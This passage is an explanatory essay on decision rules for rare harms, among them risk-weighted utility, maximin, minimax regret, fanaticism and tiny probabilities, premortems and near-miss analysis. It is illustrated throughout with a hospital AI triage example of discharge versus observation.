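The outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on run from worst to best, and the sum starts at i = 2. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with an 80% chance gets a weight of 64%, and one with a 30% chance gets 9%. Buchak's example is a choice between a start-up and a dull, stable job. The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01 and the job guarantees 4, but with r(p) = p² the start-up is worth only 3.10.

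With the patient's losses counted as negative utilities, discharge has a value of −1,000 + 0.99² × 1,000 = −19.9. This is a risk-weighted loss of 19.9, against 12 for staying, so the patient stays. Squaring the probability gives the same result as averaging the worse of two independent draws, and the chance that at least one of two such patients has a heart attack is 1.99%. The function r(p) = p² therefore nearly doubles the weight of a rare harm but never more than doubles it. At a 50% chance of a heart attack, the risk-weighted loss is 750, one and a half times the expected loss.

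Maximin, one of two older rules that don't use probabilities, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, 2022). The worst loss from discharge is 1,000 and the worst from observation is 12, so under maximin the patient stays if there is any chance of a heart attack. Because only the worst outcome counts, maximin treats a one-in-a-million chance of a heart attack and a 50% chance as equally bad. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) fixes this by letting r rise to infinity. The worst outcome can then take priority over everything else, but if two options differ only in how likely the worst outcome is, the safer one still ranks higher.

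Minimax regret compares each option with whatever would have been best in the circumstances:

regret = loss from the option − smallest loss available in those circumstances

Discharging a patient who has a heart attack brings a regret of 1,000 − 12 = 988, and keeping a well patient brings a regret of 12, so observation has the smaller maximum regret. Minimax regret is less extreme than maximin when the cautious option carries a large loss. If the alternative to discharge were a risky operation with a certain loss of 600, the operation would be the best choice under maximin, because 600 is less than 1,000. But the operation's maximum regret would be 600 and discharge's would be 1,000 − 600 = 400, so discharge would be the best choice under minimax regret.

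Adding an option that nobody would choose can change that verdict. Suppose a second operation has a loss of 1,100 for a well patient and 0 for one with a heart attack. The smallest loss available in a heart attack is now 0, so the maximum regret from discharge rises to 1,000. The first operation's stays at 600 and the second's is 1,100, so the first operation now has the smallest maximum regret. A University of Washington problem set, *Risk Weighted Expected Utility*, treats this as a breach of Chernoff's condition, which requires that removing a third option not change the choice between the other two. Expected utility and Buchak's rule both satisfy the condition.

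| Rule | Discharge at 1% | Observation | Better option at 1% | Observation is better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 | 12 | Discharge | 1.2% |
| VaR, 5% | 0 | 12 | Discharge | 5% |
| Risk-weighted loss, r(p) = p² | 19.9 | 12 | Observation | about 0.6% |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | 200 | 12 | Observation | 0.06% |
| Minimax regret | 988 | 12 | Observation | any chance |
| Maximin | 1,000 | 12 | Observation | any chance |

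### From one patient to many

These figures are for a patient considered alone. If a hospital applies the same rules to its total loss over a large group, most of the disagreement disappears, because independent cases average out. For 1,000 patients who each have a 1% chance of a heart attack, a hospital that uses r(p) = p² would calculate a risk-weighted loss of about 11,800 from discharging them all, against 12,000 for observation. It would therefore discharge them all if it decided for the group, even though it would keep each of them if it decided one at a time.

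Expected shortfall favors discharge only when the group of patients is larger. For 1,000 patients, the expected shortfall of discharge is about 17,000, still well above the 12,000 for observation. For 100,000 patients, it is about 1,065,000, against 1,200,000 for observation, so discharge is better.

Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, turns this into an objection to Buchak. If a rational person's attitudes to risk apply to whole courses of action, risk-weighted theory recommends roughly what expected utility theory does, so it isn't a real alternative. If those attitudes apply to each choice separately, Thoma argues, the theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

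Losses average out over many decisions only if the failures are independent. For the shared fault described earlier, with its 1% chance of 10,000 failures at once, the expected loss at 1,000 per failure is 100,000, the risk-weighted loss is 199,000 and the expected shortfall is 2 million. These figures stay that far apart however many decisions the system makes, so the choice of rule matters far more for common-cause failures than for independent ones.

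### The case for expected utility

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximizing the average of some utility function. Buchak rejects the independence axiom. Under this axiom, a person who prefers gamble A to gamble B should also prefer a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, as long as the other 90% is the same in both cases. The rationale is that the other 90% gives no reason to change one's mind about A and B.

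A hospital that weights risk with r(p) = p² can choose a protocol before a test and then prefer to break it once the result arrives. Suppose a blood test flags 10% of patients, who then have a 1% chance of a heart attack, and everyone else is certainly well and goes home. Before the test, discharging flagged patients gives an overall heart attack risk of 0.1% and a risk-weighted loss of 2.0. Keeping them gives a 10% chance of losing 12, which has a risk-weighted loss of 2.28, so the hospital writes a protocol that sends flagged patients home. After the test flags a patient, discharge has a risk-weighted loss of 19.9 and keeping the patient has a loss of 12, so the same rule favors keeping the patient, against the protocol.

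Expected loss never reverses like this. Discharge has the lower expected loss both before the test (1.0 against 1.2 for observation) and after it (10 against 12). But expected shortfall can reverse, as it does here if the test flags 2% of patients. Discharge then has the lower expected shortfall before the test (4 against 4.8) and the higher one after it (200 against 12).

A hospital that foresees its own change of mind might accept an extra 0.1 per patient to make the protocol binding, since 2.1 is still less than 2.28. But it could get the same result without the extra 0.1 by sticking to the plan. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses cases like this to defend the axioms. In the simplest, a professor prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The professor pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. Gustafsson finds compelling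 arguments of this kind for independence, completeness and transitivity, and a slightly weaker one for continuity, the remaining axiom.

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, agrees that it would be irrational to choose at each moment without considering later choices, but there are two other ways to choose over time. A resolute person makes a plan and keeps to it, so a resolute hospital would discharge flagged patients and pay nothing. A sophisticated person treats their later choices as fixed, much as they would treat another person's. Buchak argues that a sophisticated person never had the option of following the protocol for free, so passing it up isn't irrational. Buchak concedes that anyone who accepts sophisticated choice and still thinks it irrational to end up with the worse plan has to reject risk-weighting. Gustafsson also argues against resolute choice.

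Resoluteness seems less strange in an institution than in a person. Hospitals write protocols so that doctors won't decide each case afresh. But a hospital that commits itself to one policy for thousands of independent patients is in Thoma's situation, where risk-weighting and expected utility lead to nearly the same choices.

### Making the loss bigger instead

Defenders of expected utility also reply that a very bad outcome can simply have a very low utility. If the original table's loss for a missed heart attack is too small and should be 2,000, the break-even probability falls to 0.6%, almost exactly the threshold from Buchak's rule. For rare harms to single patients, r(p) = p² is hard to tell apart from a doubled loss, and much of the dispute is about whether the factor of two belongs in the utilities or in the weights given to probabilities.

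Buchak answers that people can dislike a gamble for different reasons. One person refuses a coin flip between no coffee and two cups because they can't enjoy a second cup. Another would enjoy the second cup as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting one. Under expected utility, both people must be described as not valuing the second cup much, which is false of the second person.

Representing all caution through utilities can also have absurd results. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if an expected-utility maximizer would refuse a coin-flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse a coin-flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum. So someone this cautious about small bets either isn't maximizing expected utility or would refuse to risk $1,000 for an even chance of a billion dollars.

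The best-known evidence for Buchak's side is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The first is between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million. The second is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the 10% chance of $5 million in the first choice and the certain million in the second. No utilities can justify both. Preferring the certain million means an 11% chance of $1 million is worth more than a 10% chance of $5 million plus a 1% chance of nothing, and the first choice means the opposite. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the options these people pick have the higher value in both choices, at 0.02 against 0.0121 in the first and 1 against 0.9901 in the second.

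The evidence that people reason in Buchak's way is thin. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, reports an early experiment in which about 40% of participants made Allais's pair of choices, although 80% picked the argument matching those choices as more logical. When the experimenter presented the choices differently, the share picking that argument fell to 50%. A later study asked 38 people about health outcomes instead of money, and 14 made the Allais choices. Of the seven who explained both choices, two gave reasons that fit risk-weighting, two seemed to be judging gains and losses against a shifting starting point, and three combined both kinds of reasoning.

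In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Richard Pettigrew (2020) argues that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can, if it describes outcomes in enough detail. For example, getting nothing after turning down a certain million could count as a worse outcome than simply getting nothing. Pettigrew also argues that risk-weighted values are poor estimates. A bet that pays 100 on heads is worth 50 to an expected-utility maximizer and 25 to someone who uses r(p) = p², and the same is true of a bet on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors for the two bets add up to 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second. Buchak replies that an option's value ranks how well it serves someone's aims and isn't meant to predict the result, though she counts it as a disadvantage of her theory that values can no longer be read as predictions.

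A more practical problem arises in any system that calculates losses in stages. Suppose a missed heart attack kills one patient in ten, with a loss of 10,000, and otherwise does no lasting harm, so that its average loss is still 1,000. Discharge then has a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000, and a risk-weighted loss of about 20. But if a program first calculated a risk-weighted loss for the heart attack, it would get 1,900, and using that figure in the discharge decision would give about 38, because the program would have applied the risk weighting twice. Buchak warns that risk weights belong only on final outcomes. Expected loss, by contrast, is 10 whether it is calculated in one stage or several.

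Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, apply the objection to the Allais case itself. They argue that a million dollars isn't a final outcome, because a person might spend it well or badly, and that once the calculation includes those possibilities, Buchak's theory no longer easily reproduces the choices it was supposed to explain. Buchak had answered that people treat the prizes as final outcomes, and that realistic distributions of outcomes are skewed, since money mostly makes the worst lives less likely.

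The case for expected utility is stronger for a hospital or company that makes many independent decisions, as long as it assigns honest values to its losses. Risk-weighting is easier to defend for one person facing one large gamble. The function r describes a person's attitude to risk, so an AI system that used it would have to get that attitude from someone.

### When nobody knows the probability

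Every rule in the table that uses probabilities needs a definite value for each one. Suppose again that experts will say only that the chance of a heart attack is between 0.5% and 5%, so the expected loss from discharge is between 5 and 50. One cautious rule, which decision theorists call gamma-maximin, picks the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. The worst expected loss is 50 for discharge and 12 for observation, so the rule keeps the patient for observation. A milder rule takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best expected losses. It favors observation if the worst case gets a weight above about 16%.

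People often act as though they used such a rule. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single estimate of the number of black balls justifies both preferences. Gamma-maximin justifies both because it compares bets by their lowest possible chance of winning, which is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, but 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

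*Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) argues that this dislike of unknown odds is reasonable outside the laboratory. If two models of a situation contradict each other, people probably don't understand the situation, and the truth may be something neither model includes.

Precautionary principles apply similar thinking to public policy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a leading critic of the general principle, but he proposed several versions for catastrophes. According to Farber, the mildest version requires regulators only to consider highly unlikely catastrophes. A stronger version requires them to add a margin of safety, much like insurance, with its size depending on its cost. The strongest requires them to identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. Sunstein later supported maximin for some catastrophic risks, with limits to keep its use sensible.

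The philosopher Stephen Gardiner had suggested similar limits on the use of maximin in 2006, borrowing them from John Rawls. On this view, maximin is reasonable when nobody can give reliable probabilities, when people care little about gaining more than the minimum they can guarantee, and when the other options could end in something unacceptable. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. The case of the patient with the unknown risk seems to meet these conditions, since discharge can gain at most 12 but could lead to the patient's death.

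Without the demand for realism, a tiny risk can reverse the decision under maximin. Suppose an observed patient has a one-in-a-million chance of catching a fatal infection on the ward. This adds only 0.001 to the expected loss from observation, but it raises the worst loss to 12 + 1,000 = 1,012. The worst loss from discharge is 1,000, so maximin now favors discharge.

Sunstein's main objection to strong precautionary principles is closely related. Every option, including doing nothing, could lead to disaster, so a rule that forbids any action with a possible disaster forbids them all. For example, a regulator who blocks a drug because it might kill people may let others die for lack of it. Martin Peterson went further in 2006 and proved that precautionary rules for decisions with possible fatal outcomes conflict with a few plausible conditions on rational choice. Gardiner's version of the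 principle avoids Sunstein's objection by applying only when one option is acceptably safe, so it gives no guidance when every option is dangerous.

Farber calls maximin a blunt tool, especially when caution is expensive. He prefers the weighted average of best and worst cases because it requires officials to state openly how pessimistic they are. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed another approach, Robust Decision Making, to look for better options. Analysts use computer models to test each policy under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions under which it fails, and redesign it.

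A small version of this works for the patient. Suppose a second blood test has a loss of 2 and catches 90% of heart attacks with no false alarms, and the hospital keeps only the patients who test positive. The expected loss is about 2.6 if the risk is 0.5% and 7.5 if it is 5%. Testing is better than both discharge and observation across the whole range, so the hospital doesn't need to know which figure is right.

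### Ignoring small chances and exaggerating them

People who judge risks without the mathematics don't reliably err towards caution. Sunstein used the term "probability neglect" for the tendency to react to how frightening an outcome is and hardly at all to how likely it is. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, point out that people either treat small probabilities as zero or give them far too much weight.

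Their example of the first is driving. Suppose a trip at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. If a fatal crash counts as a loss of a million and the extra travel time as a loss of 0.1, slowing down reduces the expected loss from crashes by 0.5 and adds only 0.1 in lost time. Most people drive at the limit anyway, and still want to after hearing the figures. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, on the other hand, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the extra driving caused a significant rise in deaths.

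A common explanation is that people underweight risks they know from experience, in which the accident has almost never happened, and overweight risks that someone describes to them. A recent bad experience can make people overweight a familiar risk too. This is a reason to distrust one's sense that a rare harm is negligible, or that it outweighs everything else, since either feeling can be strong at the same probability.

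### Tiny chances of enormous harm

An AI agent that minimized expected loss, with no limit on how large a loss could be, would be open to manipulation by anyone who threatened a large enough one. Philosophers illustrate this problem with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for money and promises or threatens something vast. Suppose the stranger asks for 12 units of money and threatens to cause a loss of 10³⁰ units by powers unknown to science. If the chance that this is true is 1 in 10²⁰, the expected loss from refusing is 10¹⁰ units, so expected value favours paying. If the chance is smaller, the stranger can threaten a larger loss.

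One answer is that bigger threats are less believable. If the probability that a threat is real falls at least as fast as the threatened loss grows, a mugger gains nothing by threatening a larger loss. This helps with muggers, but the probability may not fall fast enough in every case.

The underlying view, which philosophers call fanaticism, holds that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better than the certain benefit. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that this view is right. In his example, Dyson's Wager, someone can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to speculative physics research with a tiny chance of bringing about an astronomical number of happy lives. Nick Bostrom has applied similar reasoning to extinction, suggesting that, given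 how many people could live over the next billion years, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point could be worth a hundred times as much as saving a million lives.

Wilkinson defends fanaticism by arguing from what people must accept if they reject it. They must turn down some trades that would make a benefit slightly less likely but enormously larger. They must either treat gambles with the same structure differently or let minute differences in probability decide everything. Their choices can also depend on distant events that their actions won't affect. For example, suppose the value of extra happy lives levels off as the world's total approaches some limit. Whether a gamble is worthwhile then depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and therefore on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends this last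 argument against later critics and adds that opponents of fanaticism must often refuse to make a judgement they already know they would make if they learned more.

The rival proposal is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. It goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who also devised the puzzle that makes it attractive. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the average payout, so the average has no limit, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. If players ignore anything less likely than one in a million, only the first 19 tosses count and the game is worth $19. Bradley Monton has revived this approach, largely to avoid fanaticism.

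It is harder to say how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000. An AI system that applied this threshold to a million decisions, each with a chance of serious harm just below it, would ignore nearly 100 expected harms. Ignoring a fatal risk of 1 in 2 million on each of a billion car journeys would mean ignoring 500 expected deaths. Anyone who rounds small probabilities down to zero therefore has to add up the risk across all the occasions first.

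The rule also depends on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. The patient's 1% chance of a heart attack is only a 7-in-a-million chance of one in any particular minute of the day. Under Buffon's line, a hospital could ignore the risk in every minute, and so ignore the heart attack. Petra Kosonen has developed a version that avoids this by ranking all the outcomes from worst to best and cutting off both ends up to a small total probability. For losses, this works much like VaR. A 5% cut-off would remove the heart attack from the discharge decision, so the approach is only safe if the cut-off is far below the probability of any harm that matters in practice.

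Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities has implications that are hard to accept. They imagine a dying person with a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life, who can swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further swap multiplies the chance by 0.999 and the years by ten. Each swap looks good, but after 50,000 of them, the person has given up a certain year for less than one chance in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long life.

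Beckstead and Thomas call someone who takes every swap reckless and someone who stops at some point timid, because stopping means turning down a gain, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to give up transitivity by holding that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which exposes the person to Gustafsson's money pumps. Expected value with unlimited utilities is reckless, while rounding small probabilities to zero or capping utility is timid.

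The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes the paradox as a reason to trust the mathematics less. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), he argues that people can put decision theory aside when it gives bad results for huge values, since they managed without it for most of history. That is sensible for a person with good judgement, but less help to a programmer, who has to specify in advance when a program should stop calculating.

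### One in a thousand and one in 10²⁰

None of this justifies ignoring a harm with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A hospital can check a figure like that, because if it is right, a run of 3,000 discharges without a heart attack will happen only about 5% of the time. Over a million decisions, about 1,000 people would be harmed at that rate. The stakes needn't be astronomical either, because a loss of 12,000 is enough to justify accepting a loss of 12 to prevent it. At a loss of 1,000, the rules still disagree about how cautious to be, though the harm counts under all of them. The expected loss of discharge is 1 and the risk-weighted loss is 2, both below 12, while the expected shortfall is 20.

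A probability of 1 in 10²⁰ is different in each of these ways. A system making a billion decisions a day would take about 270 million years to produce one expected failure, so nobody could test the figure, and it has to come from an argument. The small chance that the argument is wrong matters far more than the figure, as Ord and colleagues showed for the particle collider. In the mugger's case, an honest estimate could as easily be 1 in 10⁴⁰, which would reduce the expected loss from 10¹⁰ to one ten-billionth. Paying the stranger might also be as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it.

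The stakes must also be far larger. A 1-in-10²⁰ chance that all 8 billion people alive will die, at a loss of 1,000 each, has an expected loss of less than one ten-millionth. Expected shortfall multiplies that loss by 20, and r(p) = p² roughly doubles it, but both results are still far below 12. Such a chance can matter only if we count vast numbers of future lives, or losses with no upper limit. People who count them can't blame the problem on bad estimates, because the dying person in Beckstead and Thomas's example knows every probability exactly.

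For probabilities between these two, much depends on how often people run the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a one-in-a-billion chance of dying on an hour's flight is worth about a cent to one passenger. Aviation engineers design to that standard anyway, because airliners fly so many hours and a single crash can kill hundreds of people.

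## Reasoning backwards from an assumed failure

Every rule for weighing rare harms starts from a list of possible outcomes, so it gives no weight to a harm that nobody has thought of. One way to lengthen the list is to assume that a decision has already ended badly and work out how. This involves listing the chains of events that could have led there and discarding the implausible ones. The remaining chains often require the same assumption to be false, in which case the decision is safe only if that assumption holds. The last step is to add a check on the assumption, a limit on the damage if it is false, or a way to reverse the decision.

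A forecast gives the probability of a heart attack, but it doesn't explain how a patient could have one at home just after leaving a hospital. Reasoning backwards produces a set of such explanations, each with a possible safeguard, without estimating probabilities.

### A death at home

Suppose the triage system assesses a woman with chest pain who gave birth a month ago. It estimates a 5% chance of a heart attack from her symptoms, then lowers this to 0.5% after a negative blood test. Discharge then has an expected loss of 5, compared with 12 for observation, so the system recommends sending her home. Before agreeing, a doctor assumes that she has died at home of a heart attack and asks how it happened.

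| What could have happened | Is it plausible? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory mislabelled the sample, and the negative result was another patient's | Yes. Nothing in her own record would show the mistake | Draw a fresh sample |
| The training data contains few women who have recently given birth | Yes. Their heart attacks often come from a torn artery, so the usual risk factors are a poor guide | Require a doctor's approval for groups with few records |
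| Her pain came back at midnight and she waited until morning | Yes. The hospital had just told her she was well | Tell her when to return, and phone her that evening |
| A software update reversed every patient's risk score | No. Staff would soon have noticed that the sickest patients had the lowest scores | None |

Either a mislabelled sample or the gap in the training data would mean that the 0.5% estimate doesn't apply to this patient. A fresh sample checks for the first problem but not the second. The approval rule limits how often the system can act on a poorly supported estimate, and the phone call gives the hospital a chance to correct the decision if the estimate was wrong.

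A check is useful only if it doesn't depend on the assumption it is meant to test. Retesting the mislabelled tube would give the same negative result, but testing a fresh sample from the patient probably would not. A second model's output would add little if both models were trained on the same records.

The doctor should also assume that *keeping* the patient went badly wrong. The patient may have caught an infection on the ward, or taken the last free bed and left a sicker patient waiting in a corridor. A doctor who imagines only failed discharges will find only reasons against discharge. Hospitals also use a related method, failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from the steps of a process and works forwards to the harm.

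### From paths to probabilities

The table doesn't show whether the patient should go home, because the system's recommendation may still be right even though three of the four paths are plausible. To decide, someone has to estimate how likely each path is and redo the calculation with those estimates.

Say the laboratory mislabels 1 sample in 200. If it mislabelled this one, the negative result means nothing and her chance of a heart attack goes back to 5%. Her overall chance is then

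0.995 × 0.5% + 0.005 × 5% ≈ 0.52%

which hardly differs from the original estimate. The gap in the training data matters much more. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the system's estimate doesn't hold for new mothers, and that her risk in that case is 4%. The calculation, which has the same form as the one Ord and colleagues used for flawed safety reports, gives

0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.55%

That is above the 1.2% threshold, so observation is now better than discharge. The second blood test described earlier is better than both. It lowers the expected loss to about 3.7, if it works as well in new mothers as in everyone else.

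The 30% is a guess, but the doctor doesn't need an exact figure. If the risk is 4% when the estimate fails, observation has a lower expected loss than discharge whenever the chance of such a failure is above 20%. The hospital can also check its records. If they include 2,000 new mothers with chest pain, and the system's estimates were accurate for them, the hospital can rule out this failure and the estimated risk goes back to about 0.5%. Assuming a failure can therefore make a decision look safer, if it leads someone to check a doubt that turns out to be unfounded.

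### Premortems

The psychologist Gary Klein developed an exercise of this kind for teams and called it the premortem. As Klein described it in *The Pre-Mortem* (2003), it takes about an hour. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the team's plan has been a total, embarrassing disaster. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure on their own, including any they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or office politics. They take turns reading out one reason each until they have shared them all, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

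In *The premortem*, Collins retells one of Klein's examples, from a military project to build software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a previously silent team member pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops people used in the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. The exercise helped by making it acceptable for team members to share what they already knew, rather than by helping them imagine more.

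Advocates often claim that premortems make people 30% better at identifying what could go wrong. The figure goes back to Klein's *Performing a project premortem* (2007), which cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already occurred increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. Collins found that this doesn't match the original study. Participants who imagined that the event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than those who imagined that it might, but the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good.

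The 1989 experiment also gives weak support to the idea that the benefit comes from looking back from the future. Mitchell and colleagues varied the timing of an event separately from its certainty, and certainty made more difference. People who took an outcome as certain gave longer explanations with more specific episodes. For a premortem, this suggests that "the plan has failed" works better than "the plan might fail", and that people don't need to imagine seeing the future in a crystal ball.

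There is some evidence that the quality of people's ideas improves too. In an experiment by Rollier and Turner (1992), reported in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, 64 professional planners each worked on two simulated business problems. For one they read scenarios about the future, and for the other, scenarios written as if the events had already happened. They produced more planning statements with the second kind, and those plans got higher ratings on an 18-question scale. Presenting events as past also presents them as certain, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Some planners also benefited much more than others.

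Rollier and Turner describe an earlier exercise at a film lending library. Its managers read made-up accounts for a date five years ahead and explained how the library had got there. One manager turned against activities he had wanted to fund because he didn't like what they had led to.

The best-known test of the premortem itself measured people's confidence in a plan. Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic, according to the abstract in the 2010 ISCRAM conference proceedings, *Defining Crisis Management 3.0*. One group critiqued the plan, one listed its pros and cons, one listed only cons, one did a premortem, and a fifth served as a baseline. The premortem reduced confidence the most, about twice as much as either kind of list. After participants suggested solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem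 group.

Nobody carried out the flu plan, so the experiment can't show whether the participants' lower confidence was more accurate. People tend to be overconfident about plans, so a reduction probably helps on average, but an exercise that lowers confidence in every plan will also lower it in the good ones.

Imagining failure seems to lower confidence, and not just because of the effort of imagining an outcome. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, had 53 students evaluate a university's response to a possible security breach, which gave everyone five days to change their password. Students who did a premortem, imagining that the plan had completely failed, lost more confidence than students who imagined a complete success or did an unrelated task. The effect was large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no clear difference in confidence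 between people who did the premortem in groups and people who did it alone, but a sample that small could easily miss one.

Only one of these experiments checked the imagined failures against real ones. Collins describes a 2016 study in which 101 experienced program managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to give a torpedo a new kind of fuse. The plan came from a real project that had run into serious problems its planners had missed. Teams that did a premortem were better at finding those problems than teams that brainstormed. They also listed more risks that expert judges, who didn't know which method each team had used, rated as both creative and plausible. This is the most relevant evidence for using premortems to find rare harms, but it comes from one scenario and only about 20 teams.

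Finding a risk doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people who were predicting basketball or fantasy football results, setting health goals or solving anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but they also led people to blame imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. People who did a premortem were no more likely than the others to take steps to improve their results. A doctor who explains the imagined death by saying "she was unlucky" hasn't identified a safeguard, so it may help to ask, for each path to the death, what the hospital could have done differently.

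These were individuals making personal predictions, and teams with a shared task may behave differently. In field exercises, teams of US Army cadets committed fewer fouls when they planned with a premortem than when they used the standard military procedure, and planning took no longer.

### Disasters that nearly happened

Teams can draw some paths to failure from real events instead of inventing them all. When a nurse stops a discharge that would have killed the patient, the hospital can learn that its AI system is capable of recommending such a discharge. Organizations often miss this lesson because nobody got hurt.

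Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and the manager who failed much lower, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure. In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish how dangerous a situation feels from its calculated risk, and argue that near misses make people feel safer.

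How people describe a near miss to themselves seems to affect how they respond to risk. In research that Schneier highlighted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin studied hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that *didn't* happen underestimated the danger and took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that *almost* happened were more willing to take precautions.

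Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose a hospital thinks it equally likely that its nurses catch every dangerous discharge or only half of them. After they catch one, the probability that they catch them all rises from 50% to 67%, so the hospital has some reason to trust its nurses more. But it has also learned that the AI system makes this kind of error. If it had assumed such errors almost never happened, it should raise its estimate of the overall risk.

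NASA had the same problem with its space shuttles. On earlier flights, foam had broken off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle without causing a disaster, but in 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged *Columbia*. Research by Peter Madsen, which BYU News describes in *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, found that NASA was better at recording and learning from near misses when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of each project. *Columbia* flew at a time when staff reported few near misses.

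In *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, develops downward counterfactuals into a probabilistic method. He asks how likely it was that a small change would have turned a past event into a disaster. The result is a table of alternative losses and their probabilities for each event, whereas the usual records list only the loss that happened. Analysts can also start with a huge loss and look for past events that could have produced it, which makes the method useful for reverse stress tests.

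In several of Woo's cases, luck prevented a worse outcome. In January 2013, terrorists attacked a gas plant at In Amenas in Algeria and tried to blow it up, but a stray bullet cut the power and the plant shut down automatically. Insurers recorded the attack as a hostage crisis. In 1991, a fire in the hills east of San Francisco Bay destroyed more than 3,800 homes, and firefighters regained control only when the wind changed. Woo estimates a chance of a few percent that the wind would have lasted another half-day, in which case losses could have far exceeded the actual $2.7 billion.

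Before the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* sank in 2012, its crew had made a habit of sailing very close to shore to give passengers and islanders a better view. Each uneventful trip could have seemed like evidence that the practice was safe. Woo argues that analyzing those earlier trips would have revealed the danger, because they left almost no room for a navigation error.

Looking at what might have happened can also justify a precaution that seemed wasteful. In 1976, the authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe evacuated many residents because they feared a major volcanic eruption. It never came, and critics have long called the evacuation unnecessary. Woo cites a later analysis that estimated the probability of an eruption from the evidence available at the time and found that the danger had warranted the evacuation.

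Hindsight makes some of these cases look clearer than they were. In December 1994, hijackers planned to crash a passenger jet into the Eiffel Tower, and French commandos stormed the plane after an informant revealed the plan. Woo estimates at least a 10% chance that the informant would have failed, and argues that a successful attack would have led airlines to change their hijacking rules years before September 11, 2001. But that plot stands out now because of what happened in 2001. In 1995, safety officials could have listed near-disasters that each called for a different precaution, without knowing which would matter.

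Near misses can also improve an estimate of how often harm occurs, which is valuable when disasters are too rare to count. Suppose a hospital's system wrongly recommends discharge for 10 heart attack patients a year, and nurses have a 90% chance of catching each mistake. In many years, the hospital will record no deaths. Counting each of the 10 mistakes as a tenth of a missed heart attack gives the correct average of one a year.

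Analysts who ask only how events could have been *worse* will overestimate the risk. Over ten years, the same hospital would expect 100 mistakes, of which nurses catch 90 and miss 10. If an analyst counts the 10 missed heart attacks in full and adds a tenth for each of the 90 near misses, the total is 19, nearly double the correct figure of 10. The analyst also has to ask how likely the disasters were to end well, and count each of them as a tenth too.

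### Why a detailed failure seems more likely

Explaining how something could happen tends to make it seem more probable. Psychologists call this explanation bias and have found it even when people know the event is hypothetical. Someone who has just written a convincing account of how a patient could die will therefore tend to overestimate how likely that death is.

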